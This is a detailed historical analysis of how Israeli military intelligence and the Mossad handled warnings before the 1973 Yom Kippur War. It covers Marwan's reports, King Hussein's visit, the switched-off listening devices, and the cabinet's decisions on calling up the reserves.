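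Adding Syria raises the estimated chance of war even for someone who assumes that the Egyptian build-up had an 80% chance of happening without a war. Suppose the Syrian build-up independently had a 50% chance of happening without one. The chance of seeing both without a war is then only 40%. If a planned war would produce both with a probability of 90%, seeing both raises the chance of war to about 10.6%. This may overstate the effect somewhat, because the deployments may not have been independent. A tense autumn could have put both armies on alert.

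None of these figures would have justified telling ministers that war was probable, since even at 32%, peace is about twice as likely as war. But 32% is nearly six times 5.6%, and a government deciding whether to call up its reserves would want to know which risk it faced.

### What the deception added

Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* describes a plan by the Egyptian leadership to hide its preparations and distort Israeli assessments. The exercise was the main cover, and the commission accepted that Egypt had misled the Israeli army with it. Earlier manoeuvres had made it more believable. Gulf News' *Lessons from the Arab-Israeli 1973 war*, an opinion article, describes many manoeuvres in 1972 that did not lead to war. Whether or not Egypt held them for that purpose, each one that ended without an attack gave AMAN another reason to expect the same of the next.

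Egypt and Syria also exploited the belief that they were deterred. Shai cites a post-war Israeli army investigation, which found that the two countries knew how much weight Israel gave to Arab fear and so supplied it with plenty of false information about how frightened they were. AMAN seems to have taken such reports as confirmation, but they should have counted for very little, because a country preparing a surprise attack may send out signs of fear just as a frightened country may.

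The deception's effect is hard to measure, partly because Israel held back the ten pages on the subject when it published the commission's report in 1995. Ahram Online describes the plan as a masterly success, but Egyptian writers have an obvious interest in saying so. Israeli officers do too, since falling for a brilliant trick is less embarrassing than misreading an army in plain view. Because the deception could not hide the troops, it could only offer a reason for their presence, and it worked because AMAN was already inclined to believe that reason.

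Israel also had a hint that the exercise might be part of the attack. At the meeting on 5 October, the Mossad reminded its source of an earlier report that a war might develop out of a large Egyptian exercise, and he confirmed that this was now happening. AMAN had been treating "exercise" and "war" as competing explanations. But if Egypt meant to use an exercise as cover, Israel would see signs of an exercise before a war too, so those signs were little reason to relax.

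## Which warnings reached Israel, and what happened to each?

Ashraf Marwan, the Egyptian whose reports had led to the Concept, also reported that Sadat no longer held to it. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Marwan told the Mossad some time after April 1973 that Sadat no longer thought he needed to match Israel in the air, because his anti-aircraft missiles would cover a short advance. In early September, Marwan reported that Sadat had told the king of Saudi Arabia he would go to war "soon, very soon".

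By then Marwan had less credibility, because in April he had sent the code word for imminent war and given mid-May as the date, and no war came. His later report about the missiles gave no date, so the lack of war in May did not contradict it. It described a change in what Egypt thought it needed to go to war. AMAN needed to know this, but it did not revise the Concept.

### The Golan and King Hussein, 24–26 September

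The army's own northern commander, Major General Yitzhak Hofi, raised the alarm about the Golan. On 24 September he told Dayan and the General Staff that Syrian tanks were massing at an unprecedented rate, behind an unprecedented number of anti-aircraft missile batteries, and that Israel had no natural barrier on the Golan. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, reconstructs this briefing from the Agranat report and sees it as the point when Dayan began to treat a limited Syrian attack as an immediate danger.

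The next evening King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was officially at war with Israel, came secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see Meir. He told her that Sadat and Asad, whom he had met in Cairo two weeks earlier, would not tolerate the existing situation much longer and had asked whether Jordan would join an attack. He then passed on a report from a very sensitive source in Syria. Ynet quotes him as saying that Syrian units that should have been training had moved into "pre-jump positions" in the past two days, along with their aircraft and missiles. Meir asked whether Syria might act without Egypt. Hussein did not think so and believed the two would cooperate.

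Accounts differ on how explicit Hussein's warning was. When Israeli newspapers revealed the meeting in 1993, they wrote that he had warned of an attack and that Meir had ignored him. Zeira said much the same, which suited him because it shifted some of the blame to her. Hussein maintained that he learned of the war only when it broke out, while he was riding his motorcycle through Amman, but an Arab king could hardly have admitted to warning Israel. Brookings gives an account between these two, in which Hussein had no date to give but made it clear that war was coming on two fronts.

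Ynet's version of Hussein's words is somewhat weaker than that. He said of the Syrian positions, "Whether it has any specific significance or not, no one knows," although he added that one had to treat such matters as facts. He was explicit that Syria was ready, but not that it had decided to attack. In answer to a question, he gave his own opinion that Egypt would take part.

Hussein's opinion that Egypt must be involved was still the most valuable thing he said. He and AMAN agreed that Syria would not fight alone. AMAN thought Egypt was unready and concluded that Syria would stay quiet too, whereas Hussein had good reason to think Syria was ready and inferred that Egypt would join it. An analyst who took his report seriously would have had to look at the Egyptian exercise again.

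One analyst, Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, took the king's warning seriously. He headed AMAN's Jordan desk and was listening to the meeting from another room. He told Shalev that the "bottom line" was war with Egypt and Syria, and Shalev called him an alarmist. Keniezer also told his colleague on the Syrian desk, who did not routinely see reports from the king, about the warning. Reuven Hazak, the Shin Bet officer in charge of the meeting, remembered an intelligence officer jumping up and exclaiming "War!", though he told this story decades later.

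Meir telephoned Dayan around midnight, within hours of the warning. The next day Dayan discussed the message with Zeira and Shalev, who considered it vague and probably guesswork. According to Ynet, the link with Egypt dropped out of these discussions, leaving only the possibility that Syria might carry out a limited operation in revenge for the aircraft it had lost on 13 September. Dayan visited the Golan on the 26th and ordered some tanks there, and Meir left for Strasbourg. The warning strengthened the garrison a little but did not change the intelligence estimate.

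### Reports of a Syrian attack plan, 30 September – 3 October

On 30 September the CIA passed on a further report from Jordan's Syrian source that three infantry and two armoured divisions were ready to attack at twilight, on a date the source did not know. Israel told the CIA not to worry. Yigael Yadin, a member of the Agranat Commission, later asked who had approved the reply to an American query about the Syrian plan. According to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal failures of Yom Kippur War*, Brigadier General Yisrael Lior, Meir's military secretary, answered that the services handled 99% of such assessments without guidance from above.

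The reply mattered because the Americans might have served as a second opinion. On 4 October the United States Intelligence Board's *Combined Watch Report* (1973) still described major hostilities as "unlikely for the immediate future", with only a slightly higher risk of local fighting. This could have reassured an Israeli minister. But James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, later recalled that in Washington "the U.S. mind set was the Israelis know best", so the American judgement in part repeated AMAN's own.

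AMAN circulated the warning of a Syrian attack but discounted it. A top-secret review it distributed on 2 October, which The Jerusalem Post quotes, opened with information that a major Syrian attack to occupy the Golan was expected from the end of September. The review then detailed the Syrian army's preparations, but concluded that the Syrians were far from believing that they could succeed alone, mainly because they were weak in the air.

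Other reports on the plan did not reach Meir. The Mossad received a telegram about it on 1 October and more the next day. Yadin established that AMAN had given the raw telegrams to Dayan and Elazar but had left them out of its briefings, and Lior said he was hearing of them for the first time. Alfred Eini, Zamir's aide, explained that the Mossad had assumed that whatever it gave AMAN would reach the prime minister. Yadin called this "doubly dangerous", because everyone relied on AMAN to distribute reports as well as to assess them. But the Mossad was free to send Meir its raw material, and had done so during the alarm in April. Yadin asked Eini what had been different this time, and Eini said he could not tell.

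Everyone could see the deployments themselves. By 3 October Syria had 850 tanks near the Golan, compared with 250 during the May alarm, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, compared with two. AMAN kept reminding ministers that it had been right in May, but on the Syrian front at least, the two situations had little in common.

### The canal and Lieutenant Siman-Tov

The Egyptian build-up more closely resembled the one in May. Lieutenant Colonel Yonah Bendman, who headed AMAN's Egyptian desk, told the commission that his analysts had correctly identified the May build-up as an exercise and were therefore confident of doing so again. Bob describes his testimony in *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. But when the May exercise ended, the anti-aircraft missiles, many of the artillery units and much of the bridging equipment had stayed near the canal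 instead of returning to barracks, as they would after an ordinary exercise.

Israeli lookouts on the canal reported large convoys arriving during the first days of October. According to The Forward, they saw the Egyptians raising their sand ramparts every day, to get a better line of fire into the Israeli rear, and preparing launch sites for rubber boats. General Albert Mendler, who commanded the only armoured division in the Sinai, thought this looked like war, but AMAN attributed the activity to the exercise.

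Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, argued in a paper on 1 October that the exercise was a cover for a real crossing. When he got no response, he wrote a longer paper on 3 October. Geller reports in *Israel Military Intelligence* that Siman-Tov's superior ignored both papers and that they did not influence the estimate at headquarters.

Keniezer had already drawn the same conclusion as Siman-Tov from different evidence, so Geller is wrong to write that only one of AMAN's researchers resisted the Concept. Judging by his testimony, Brigadier General Avraham Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, had also reached that conclusion, and he warned the commander of the navy on 30 September. Siman-Tov's papers were unusual in arguing that the exercise was itself part of the attack, as Marwan would tell Zamir two days after the second paper. Each of the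 three would have had a better case if they had seen one another's work, but they served in different parts of the organisation and reported to different superiors.

### The photographs and the Soviet families, 4–5 October

On the night of 4–5 October, analysts received air photographs showing Egyptian and Syrian forces larger than ever before. According to Geller, officers in AMAN's research department later spoke of the photographs' "hammer-blow effect". The photographs also reached people outside the department, and on the morning of 5 October Dayan and Elazar discussed the Egyptian preparations with Zeira.

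That same night, Israel learned that the Soviet Union was flying the families of its advisers and diplomats out of Egypt and Syria. Sadat and Asad had told the Soviet ambassadors that war was near, without giving the date. A very large exercise could explain the additional tanks, bridges and ammunition, but it would not have been a reason to evacuate families. A political quarrel could have explained the flights only if the Soviet Union had fallen out with Egypt and Syria at the same time, just as both armies reached full strength.

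Zeira told a General Staff meeting that he did not know why eleven Soviet transport planes had arrived, Israel National News reports. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* quotes him as calling the Soviet departure "the most problematic and serious" of the signs, before adding that he did not see the Egyptians and Syrians attacking. AMAN's 43-paragraph written appraisal that day again ended in "low probability". AMAN had explained earlier signs by pointing to the exercise and the Syrian fears, but it kept its estimate this time even though it admitted that it had no explanation for the Soviet moves.

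### The intercept that arrived overnight

At 16:45 on 5 October, AMAN received an intercepted message of four sentences, parts of which are still secret. It reported that Soviet experts and diplomats' families were leaving Damascus because, according to the Syrians, "Egypt and Syria intend to go to war against Israel". The message appears to be the intercept that Brookings describes as a telephone call involving Iraq's ambassador in Moscow, who was close to the Soviet leadership.

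According to Shalev, this is the report that Zeira delayed distributing. Meir and Elazar saw it only at 06:35 the next morning, nearly fourteen hours after AMAN had received it. Zeira argued that the report had added nothing, and he also wrote to the commission that "we may have hoped to receive more significant news soon". He was probably referring to news from Zamir, who had flown to London to meet Marwan, since Geller writes that Zeira was waiting to hear from Zamir before doing anything.

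Some caution was reasonable, because the intercepted message was hearsay passed on through several people, and a diplomat may have been repeating a rumour. But AMAN could already see the aircraft leaving, and no one there had a better explanation. If Meir and Elazar had read the intercept at about five in the afternoon, they would have had about 21 hours before the attack. By the time they read it, Marwan's message had arrived and the intercept made almost no difference.

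### Marwan's last warning

Marwan had made contact again the night before. His message, which reached Israel at about 02:30 on 5 October, contained the code word for war and a request to meet Zamir in person. "We had never had a telegram like that," Eini told the commission.

Eini woke Zamir at once, but Zamir was half asleep and did not realise that this was a warning of war. In a second call, Zamir mentioned that Zeira had telephoned him about the Soviet departures. Eini repeated the warning, and Zamir said he would ring Zeira back. So the heads of both services had the warning before dawn. Zamir did not pass it on to Meir, Dayan or Elazar, and took a morning flight to London. Eini did not want to wake Lior, because he did not think such reports were sent to the prime minister for her to act on. In the morning he left a message for Lior, who was in a meeting and rang back shortly before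 lunch.

These hours count against any account that blames AMAN alone, because the delay arose in the Mossad's own line to Meir. Gross reports in *'Odds of war lower than low'* that Zamir complained at a 2013 conference that Meir's military secretary had received his communiqué and not passed it on for ten hours. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the telegram from London, since Lior woke Meir before four in the morning, and it may refer to the earlier alert.

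Late on 5 October Marwan told Zamir that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The full telegram, which the Israel State Archives have translated, records his description of the opening bombardment, the five or six bridges, some of them diversions, and the limited advance that would follow. He also listed two measures in the war plan that Egypt had already carried out and that Israel could check. Egyptian warships had moved to Tobruk in Libya, and Egyptian airliners had flown to Benghazi, leaving their passengers behind in London and Munich. Marwan said he was only "99 percent" certain of the attack because Sadat could change his mind at the last moment.

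He also thought that Israel might stop the attack by announcing that it knew the plan. Zamir proposed giving the details to the news agencies. Israel did not do so, and nobody can know whether it would have worked.

The warning said, in the archives' translation, that the attack would come "towards evening". Israel's leaders prepared for 18:00, but the attack began shortly before or after 14:00, depending on the account. According to Geller, the error arose in transmission. Zamir telephoned on an open line because no cipher clerk was on duty during the holiday, and "before sunset" became "sunset" and then six o'clock. Brookings says instead that Marwan gave six o'clock because that was the hour in the Egyptian war plan he knew. The Egyptian and Syrian commanders had agreed on 14:00 only on 3 October, as a compromise between attacking at dawn and at dusk.

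Both explanations could be partly right, since the plan would explain the evening timing and the telephone call would explain the false precision. The army lost about four of its last ten hours because of the error, and at 08:05 Elazar was still planning for an attack ten hours away.

AMAN passed this warning on. According to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, Zeira testified that he phoned Dayan, Elazar and Elazar's deputy as soon as he received it, and that he considered it highly valuable although its source was known for false alarms. In the minutes summarised in CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), Elazar called the message authentic, but Zeira still doubted that Sadat would attack, arguing that Sadat was in no situation that required a war.

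### Was Marwan a double agent?

Zeira later argued that Marwan had worked for Egypt all along. According to this theory, Marwan fed Israel the Concept, wearied it with false alarms, and then warned of the real attack too late to be useful and gave the wrong hour. Many Egyptians also believe this theory. After Marwan fell to his death from a London balcony in 2007, he received a hero's funeral in Cairo, and President Mubarak called him a patriot.

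The double-agent theory explains the funeral well, but so does embarrassment, since Egypt would hardly have wanted to announce that Nasser's son-in-law had sold its war plans. The theory is much worse at explaining what Marwan told Israel. He handed over Egypt's complete order of battle and its plans for the crossing. After April he reported that Sadat no longer needed the missing aircraft, which undermined the belief a double agent would have been trying to protect. And if Egypt controlled him, it is hard to see why it let him give any warning. Egypt had nothing to gain from the mobilisation of Israel's reserves, which would not have begun that morning without his message.

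The wrong hour also has an innocent explanation. According to the telegram, which refers to Marwan in the third person as if he were not the source, he went to Libya on 3 October to arrange the movement of the ships and airliners. If so, he was abroad on the day the commanders changed the hour. The Mossad's repeated internal investigations cleared him, and Brookings reports that most experts agree with them. The question probably won't be settled while the Egyptian files are closed, but the available evidence suggests he was a real spy who was sometimes wrong.

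Even if true, the theory would do little to excuse AMAN, because Israel learned of the deployments and the Soviet flights, and obtained the intercept, without Marwan's help.

### The "special means of collection"

AMAN also had secret listening devices on the Egyptian side of the canal, which its officers called the "special means of collection". Their exact nature is still classified. In May 1973 the devices helped confirm that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise, and from then on the few people who knew of them thought of them as an insurance policy. That summer, however, the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. AMAN feared losing the rest and used the devices only occasionally. Only Zeira could order them switched on.

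Colonel Menachem Digli, who headed AMAN's collection department, testified that in the week before the war he asked Zeira to do so two or three times a day, from Sunday to Thursday. Ginsburg notes in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* that Digli did not expect a war himself, but thought the situation was unusual and that AMAN should use everything it had. Zeira confirmed that he had refused.

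Zeira told the commission that his insurance against the research department being wrong was his best sources, through which he could check its conception. But he also said that his criterion for switching the devices on was "a situation of uncertainty", and that he had felt none between 1 and 4 October because the Egyptian movements looked like an exercise. These statements conflict, because insurance against being wrong is most needed when one feels certain, and his criterion would keep the devices off in that case.

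The more serious accusation is that Zeira let his superiors believe that the devices were working. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, makes the case in *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013), where he calls this the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise. He relies largely on the testimony given to the Agranat Commission:

- Elazar said that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. According to an officer who spoke to him later, he had asked Zeira twice in that week whether AMAN was using all its sources, and Zeira had said yes.
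- Dayan said he had been certain that the devices were on, and that this was a large part of why he thought Egypt could not plan a war unnoticed. On the morning of 5 October he asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet."
- Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, said that he was "shocked, not surprised" to hear that they had been off. Meir had not known either, according to Ynet's *Golda Meir protocols from Agranat Commission released*.

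All of these witnesses had a reason to say they had been misled, but their accounts agree, and Zeira's answers did not contradict them on the main point. When the commission asked why he had not consulted Elazar, he said he did not usually pass decisions upwards. He said he owed reports only to the chief of staff and was not responsible for what Dayan or Meir knew. He had answered Dayan's question without referring to the devices.

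In a further defence forty years later, Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the operator proving that the devices were on from Thursday night until 11:00 on Friday, 5 October, and had picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis, who has no wish to exonerate him, has seen a telegram from that Friday listing the lines covered and the few insignificant things heard. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit responsible for the devices, insists that this was only a technical check due to end by six in the morning. Digli, by contrast, testified that Zeira first approved the devices' use on Friday night.

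If Zeira and Kipnis are right, "totally quiet" may have been literally true when Zeira said it, but it would still have misled Dayan if he took it to cover the whole week. Nobody claims that the devices were in operational use between Monday and Thursday afternoon, or that Zeira told Elazar they were. Whether Zeira meant to deceive is harder to establish. Bar-Joseph thinks he did, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) reports that he also calls Zeira's motives a mystery unlikely to be fully solved.

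Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, agrees that Zeira misled others but argues that Dayan knew the devices were off and preferred it that way, because he wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first and a new defensive line to emerge from the fighting. For this to be true, Dayan must have lied to the commission and given up knowing the hour of an attack he expected. That seems a lot to assume when a simpler explanation is that Zeira was confident and secretive and his superiors did not ask precise enough questions.

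Accounts differ on whether the devices would have picked up anything. Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence officer, says that once AMAN activated them fully, hours before the war, they confirmed that the Egyptians were preparing to fight. Zeira testified that they gave no indication of war until it started. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for collecting signals intelligence on Egypt, doubts that they would have added anything, and Kipnis points out that Egypt sent a written order, in envelopes, to turn the exercise into an attack. The Israeli army's survey of Egyptian prisoners supports the sceptics. Of some 4,000 prisoners, only one had known on 3 October when the war would start, and 95 per cent had learned of it on the morning it began, so few people on the lines could have given it away.

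But the false belief that the devices were on could do damage even if the devices were useless. Silence from a working device would have been weak evidence for peace, since few Egyptians knew about the coming attack, but these devices were switched off, so their silence was no evidence at all. Elazar told a colleague after the war that the false information had confused him, because he knew what the devices could do and took their silence to mean that everything was all right. Only Zeira and a few of his subordinates could have told him the devices were off.

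### Dissent inside AMAN

AMAN presented ministers with a single view, though there was more doubt inside the organisation than they heard. Lior testified that Meir usually received the final assessment without hearing of disagreements or alternatives, and Dayan told the commission, "I never once heard an estimate that disputed that of the Military Intelligence head".

Some warnings met with open hostility. Lieutenant Colonel Yosef Zeira, who headed a unit dealing with double agents and was the nephew of the director of military intelligence, did not believe that the Egyptian troops were only on exercise, because of how they were moving and how much ammunition and weaponry they carried. He said that superiors intimidated dissenters and had sent him out of a meeting when he would not take back his opinion. Brigadier General Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded the unit that intercepted communications,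 asked to call up 100 to 150 reservists to strengthen it. The director refused, saying that intelligence was supposed to "calm the nerves of the country" and that Ben-Porat would not get a quarter of a reservist.

Zeira's answer to Ben-Porat is revealing because calming the country is a political task. A government may reasonably decide not to alarm the public or disturb the economy. But if the head of intelligence makes that decision by leaving his collectors short of staff, ministers never learn that there was a decision to make.

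Intimidation does not explain everything, however. Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of the collection department, recalls that people could speak freely in meetings under Shalev, yet nobody raised a hand when asked whether they disagreed with AMAN's view. Bendman said that most analysts still believed on 5 October that the exercise was real. Almost all this testimony dates from after the war, when it was better to have had doubts than not. The most reliable evidence of dissent was written down at the time, as in Siman-Tov's papers, and it came mainly from people who were junior or outside the research department.

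### What became of the warnings

The table sorts the main warnings by what happened to them. AMAN interpreted some as harmless. Officials held others back, so they reached ministers late or not at all. The rest reached ministers in time, but someone influential gave them too little weight.

| Outcome | Warning | Who knew, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Explained away | Egyptian and Syrian deployments, including the photographs of 4–5 October | Ministers, throughout, with AMAN's interpretation |
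| Explained away | Syrian attack plan | Readers of AMAN's review of 2 October |
| Held back | Siman-Tov's papers, 1 and 3 October | His superior in Southern Command |
| Held back | Mossad telegrams on Syria, 1–2 October | Dayan and Elazar, but not Meir's office |
| Held back | Marwan's first alert, 5 October, 02:30 | Zamir and Zeira that night; Lior around midday |
| Held back | Intercept on the Soviet evacuation, 5 October, 16:45 | Zeira that day; Meir and Elazar at 06:35 on 6 October |
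| Passed on but discounted | King Hussein's message, 25 September | Meir at once; Dayan around midnight |
| Passed on but discounted | Departure of the Soviet families | Dayan and Elazar on the morning of 5 October |
| Passed on but discounted | Marwan's "99 percent" | Meir, Dayan and Elazar from about 04:00 on 6 October; Elazar believed it, Zeira still had doubts |

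## How did Zeira's reassurances affect what the cabinet decided?

Zeira and his deputy, Shalev, assured Israel's leaders that war was unlikely and that AMAN would notice in time if it was coming. The minutes of the meetings between December 1972 and October 1973 contain plenty of doubt about the first assurance, some of it from Meir. Hardly anyone disputed the second, and a leader who trusted it could put off calling up the reserves even if he doubted that war was unlikely.

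### December 1972

At Meir's consultation on 1 December, Zeira called the chance of a canal crossing "close to zero". Elazar, the chief of staff, raised the worst case, a simultaneous attack by Egypt and Syria. According to the Israel State Archives, he said this had "a low probability, but it is a possibility". If such an attack seemed imminent, he wanted to hit Syria first, hard enough to keep it out of any war for several years. The attack he described came ten months later, and AMAN still rated its probability as low the day before. The participants agreed to give the full cabinet only a general report, without details of how the army would respond.

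At the cabinet meeting on 3 December, Zeira told ministers that opening fire would be "an illogical act" for Egypt and very improbable, though he granted that logic did not always work in the region. The ministers of tourism, religious affairs, immigrant absorption, welfare and health spoke against relying so heavily on logic. Dayan accepted Zeira's reasoning but thought Egypt might still open fire at some later date, because Zeira had explained why war was a bad option for Sadat without showing that Sadat had a better one.

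None of the doubters asked for more troops. Two of them wanted a more flexible position in negotiations, while the police minister thought a tough position would postpone war. Meir believed war might come, but she also argued that every day Sadat and Hussein failed to get what they wanted brought peace closer. The meeting's only decision was that Meir and Dayan could approve light artillery fire on Syrian villages near the border if Syria bombed Israeli settlements.

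Zeira's estimate probably changed little in December, because nobody had proposed calling up the reserves.

### The alert of April and May 1973

When warnings of war returned in April, Meir gathered her closest advisers and the senior commanders at her home on the 18th, as Rabinovich recounts in *Golda's meltdown*. Elazar said that Israel had no interest in a war, but that if one came he wanted to hit the Arabs hard enough that they would need five years to recover. Meir wanted to ask the Americans to prevent one. Her adviser Israel Galili pointed out twice that Israel could avoid the danger by agreeing to talks about returning to the pre-1967 border. Meir did not pursue the idea that evening or in the full cabinet.

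According to minutes reported by The Jerusalem Post, Zeira told ministers on 24 April that sources he considered reliable had warned of an Egyptian and Syrian attack within the next month. He still rated the likelihood of Egypt opening fire in May as low. He argued that Egypt had no chance of winning and was probably inflating the threat to make the world believe it wanted a war. Meir answered that Israel's neighbours did not always act logically, and asked whether it mattered if a war made sense, since once it broke out it would have "its own logic".

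The government then approved a partial call-up at Elazar's request, which is the best evidence that AMAN's estimate did not bind the cabinet. Ministers could overrule the intelligence chief and take a precaution when the chief of staff was prepared to argue for it.

When no war followed the call-up in May, Elazar probably became more reluctant to ask for another. He had spent public money on a danger that Zeira had called remote, and Zeira seemed to have been right.

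The quiet spring was a poor test of either man's judgement. If, for illustration, Zeira had put the chance of war that spring at 5% and Elazar at 30%, a quiet spring would have been 95% likely by Zeira's estimate and 70% likely by Elazar's. A minister who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards have favoured Zeira by only about 58 to 42. According to Shai, AMAN instead took the spring as proof of its beliefs, and by September it was calling the new signs of war false alarms.

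The evidence is even weaker if Shai is right that Soviet pressure only postponed the attack, because AMAN's forecast was then right for the wrong reason. A sceptic could reply that nobody has shown how firm the plan was. In either case, the quiet spring did not show that Sadat feared the Israeli army, although AMAN concluded that it did.

The events of May also strengthened confidence in Zeira's promise of a warning. Shai quotes Zeira as saying that month that he did not think Egypt could surprise Israel by crossing the canal, and that "I can promise a warning". Egypt did not cross, so nobody found out whether AMAN would have foreseen a crossing, and Elazar and Dayan went into the autumn relying on an untested promise.

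### 3 October: "Thanks for calming me"

Dayan asked for the next important meeting because he was worried about the Golan. Meir had returned from Europe the previous day. Dayan told her that if the Egyptians crossed the canal, they would be in open desert with Israeli forces attacking from every side. He said the Syrians, however, might push Israel off the Golan in one quick thrust and then use the steep slopes above the Jordan as a defense against a counterattack.

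Zeira was ill, so Shalev gave the estimate. According to Rabinovich's account of the minutes, Shalev presented the evidence openly. He said that Syria could attack without further warning, had moved two squadrons of attack aircraft forward and had placed an unprecedented amount of artillery opposite the Golan. He also raised the worst case, a war on two fronts, but did not think it was reasonable to expect one, because recent material suggested that Egypt did not believe it was ready, and he thought Syria would not fight without Egypt.

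Meir asked whether Egypt might stage a diversion so that Syria could attack. Shalev replied that Asad knew his limitations. Elazar agreed with Shalev and saw no concrete danger in the near future. He added that there would be leaks if such a big machine began to move. When Meir suggested strengthening the Golan, he said this would mean either weakening the canal front or calling up reservists for an extended period.

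Shai describes two more questions that Meir asked in the discussions before the war. She asked how much warning AMAN could give on the Egyptian front, and its officers said several days. She then asked, "How will we know when we know?" They said mainly that they would see the Egyptians clearing their positions along the canal, but this was a sign of a new war of attrition, and Meir needed to know how they would recognise an all-out attack. Before 1967 the Egyptian army had to cross some 300 kilometres of desert to reach Israel's border, so Israel could watch it coming, but now it was already at the canal. Meir had found the weak point in the promise of a warning, but none of the generals or former generals in the room followed it up.

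The meeting ended without a decision. Meir shook Shalev's hand and said, "Thanks for calming me." In Rabinovich's view, the estimate was so reassuring that nobody put the military situation on the agenda of the next day's cabinet meeting, and most ministers did not learn that anyone was discussing war. The General Staff also met on 4 October and discussed only discipline, especially the dress code.

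The estimate's effect is clearest here, because it determined who took part in the decision. Rabinovich cites an Israeli general who later regretted that Meir had kept the full cabinet out. The general thought ministers such as Zerah Warhaftig, who was frightened by the prospect of war, would have asked the others to think again. Warhaftig was one of the five who had objected in December. It's less certain that he would have changed anything, since the objectors had asked for diplomacy in December, and by October there was no time for that.

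### 5 October: the estimate weakens

On the morning of Friday 5 October, after the new photographs and the news of the Soviet flights, the leaders were less confident. In Meir's office, Elazar said he still thought the Arabs would not attack, "but we have no hard information". Zeira called a joint attack "absolutely unreasonable".

At 11:30 the generals briefed the ministers who were in Tel Aviv. Zeira listed three things the Arabs could do: shell Israeli positions, carry out limited raids, or cross the canal in force and advance toward the mountain passes in central Sinai. He said all three had a low probability, and the crossing had the lowest. Sadat's actual plan, a massive crossing that would stop after ten or fifteen kilometres, was not on the list. A minister who accepted that Egypt was too weak to reach the passes might have dismissed the danger of any crossing.

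Meir doubted that Syria would gather so large a force just to shell the Golan. She had also noticed that Arab newspapers were reporting Israeli troops massing on the borders, as they had falsely reported shortly before the 1967 war. "Maybe this should tell us something," she said.

Elazar told the ministers that they could rely on at least 12 to 24 hours' warning. The war plans depended on nearly 48 hours' notice, so the army would have been short of time even if AMAN had given the warning it promised. Nobody seems to have pointed this out. Dayan firmly opposed a call-up unless the Arabs made the first hostile move, because other countries might see a call-up as an act of war.

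The ministers put off further discussion until Sunday 7 October. At Galili's suggestion, they also authorised Meir and Dayan to mobilise the reserves over Yom Kippur without convening the cabinet. So from midday on Friday, the two of them could have ordered a call-up by telephone.

*From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014) finds that Dayan, Elazar and even Zeira had begun to think war was possible, perhaps on Yom Kippur itself. But they saw no need to call up the reserves yet, because they trusted the regular army to hold the lines until the reserves arrived. AMAN was not responsible for that judgement about Israel's own forces.

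On 5 October, Elazar and Dayan were confident that the regulars could stop an all-out attack on both fronts by themselves, though the army had hardly studied the question. The Agranat Commission found that the army had no properly detailed plan for such a defence, and blamed this on total reliance on AMAN's promise of a warning. The planners had assumed that the reserves would be there.

### Elazar's alert

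Elazar did take one large precaution that day. At a General Staff meeting whose minutes appear in Ynet's *How Israel’s generals were taken by ‘complete surprise’ in 1973* (2018), Zeira reported 300 additional Egyptian guns near the canal, tanks moving towards the water, the Soviet aircraft, and the departure of most Soviet ships from Alexandria. He concluded that the likelihood of war was "low and even lower than low". He also said there were more question marks than 24 hours earlier.

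Elazar accepted the estimate, saying that war was less likely than no war. But he also asked two questions that did not depend on it, whether the enemy could attack at short notice and whether there was any positive proof that it was not about to. The enemy could, and there was no such proof. Elazar told the generals that a commentator could just say he didn't believe in a war, but they were responsible for the situation and had to take the necessary measures. He put the army on a level C alert.

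Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines although AMAN rated war as extremely unlikely. Shmuel Even's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, treats this as deliberate risk management. In Even's view, the measures fell far short because Elazar and Dayan had misjudged how hard it would be for the regulars to hold out until the reserves arrived.

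The army even prepared for a call-up it had not ordered. Israeli radio went off the air for Yom Kippur, so Elazar suggested telephoning people to ask them to turn on the army station and tell their neighbours. His deputy, Israel Tal, arranged for cars with loudspeakers in the large cities, according to Joffre in *Chief of Staff's diary details dramatic discussions before Yom Kippur War*.

The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have gone much further. It said that even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear, he should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to those facing them, and an extensive one by Friday morning. The commission was in effect saying he should have judged by what the Arab armies could do, which AMAN had reported fairly accurately, instead of waiting to learn what Sadat wanted.

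Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* reports that Elazar said after his dismissal that he would have mobilised sooner if he had received more of the information. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but AMAN kept the intercept about the Soviet departures from him on Friday evening, and he believed that the special listening devices were on. The spring alert counts against him, however, because it shows he could ask for reserves even when AMAN saw no danger.

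### 6 October: how many reservists?

Marwan's message reached the leaders before dawn on Saturday. It turned "low probability" into near certainty, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* (2023), and the army began to call up its reserves as a result. This is the strongest evidence that the estimate had been holding back mobilisation, because the Egyptian and Syrian deployments changed much less between Friday noon and Saturday morning than the leaders' beliefs about them did.

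It still took several hours to agree on how many reservists to call up. Elazar wanted a large call-up at once, Dayan disagreed, and they took the dispute to Meir at 08:05. According to the minutes cited in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, Elazar wanted 200,000 people, while Dayan proposed the air force's reserves and two armoured divisions, one for each front, a total of 50,000 to 60,000. Dayan could add more during the night if the fighting began.

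Dayan argued that if Israel called up everybody before anyone had fired a shot, the world would call it the aggressor. Elazar thought the world would say so whether the army mobilised 70,000 people or 200,000. He added that a large call-up might even help by showing the Arabs that they had lost the advantage of surprise.

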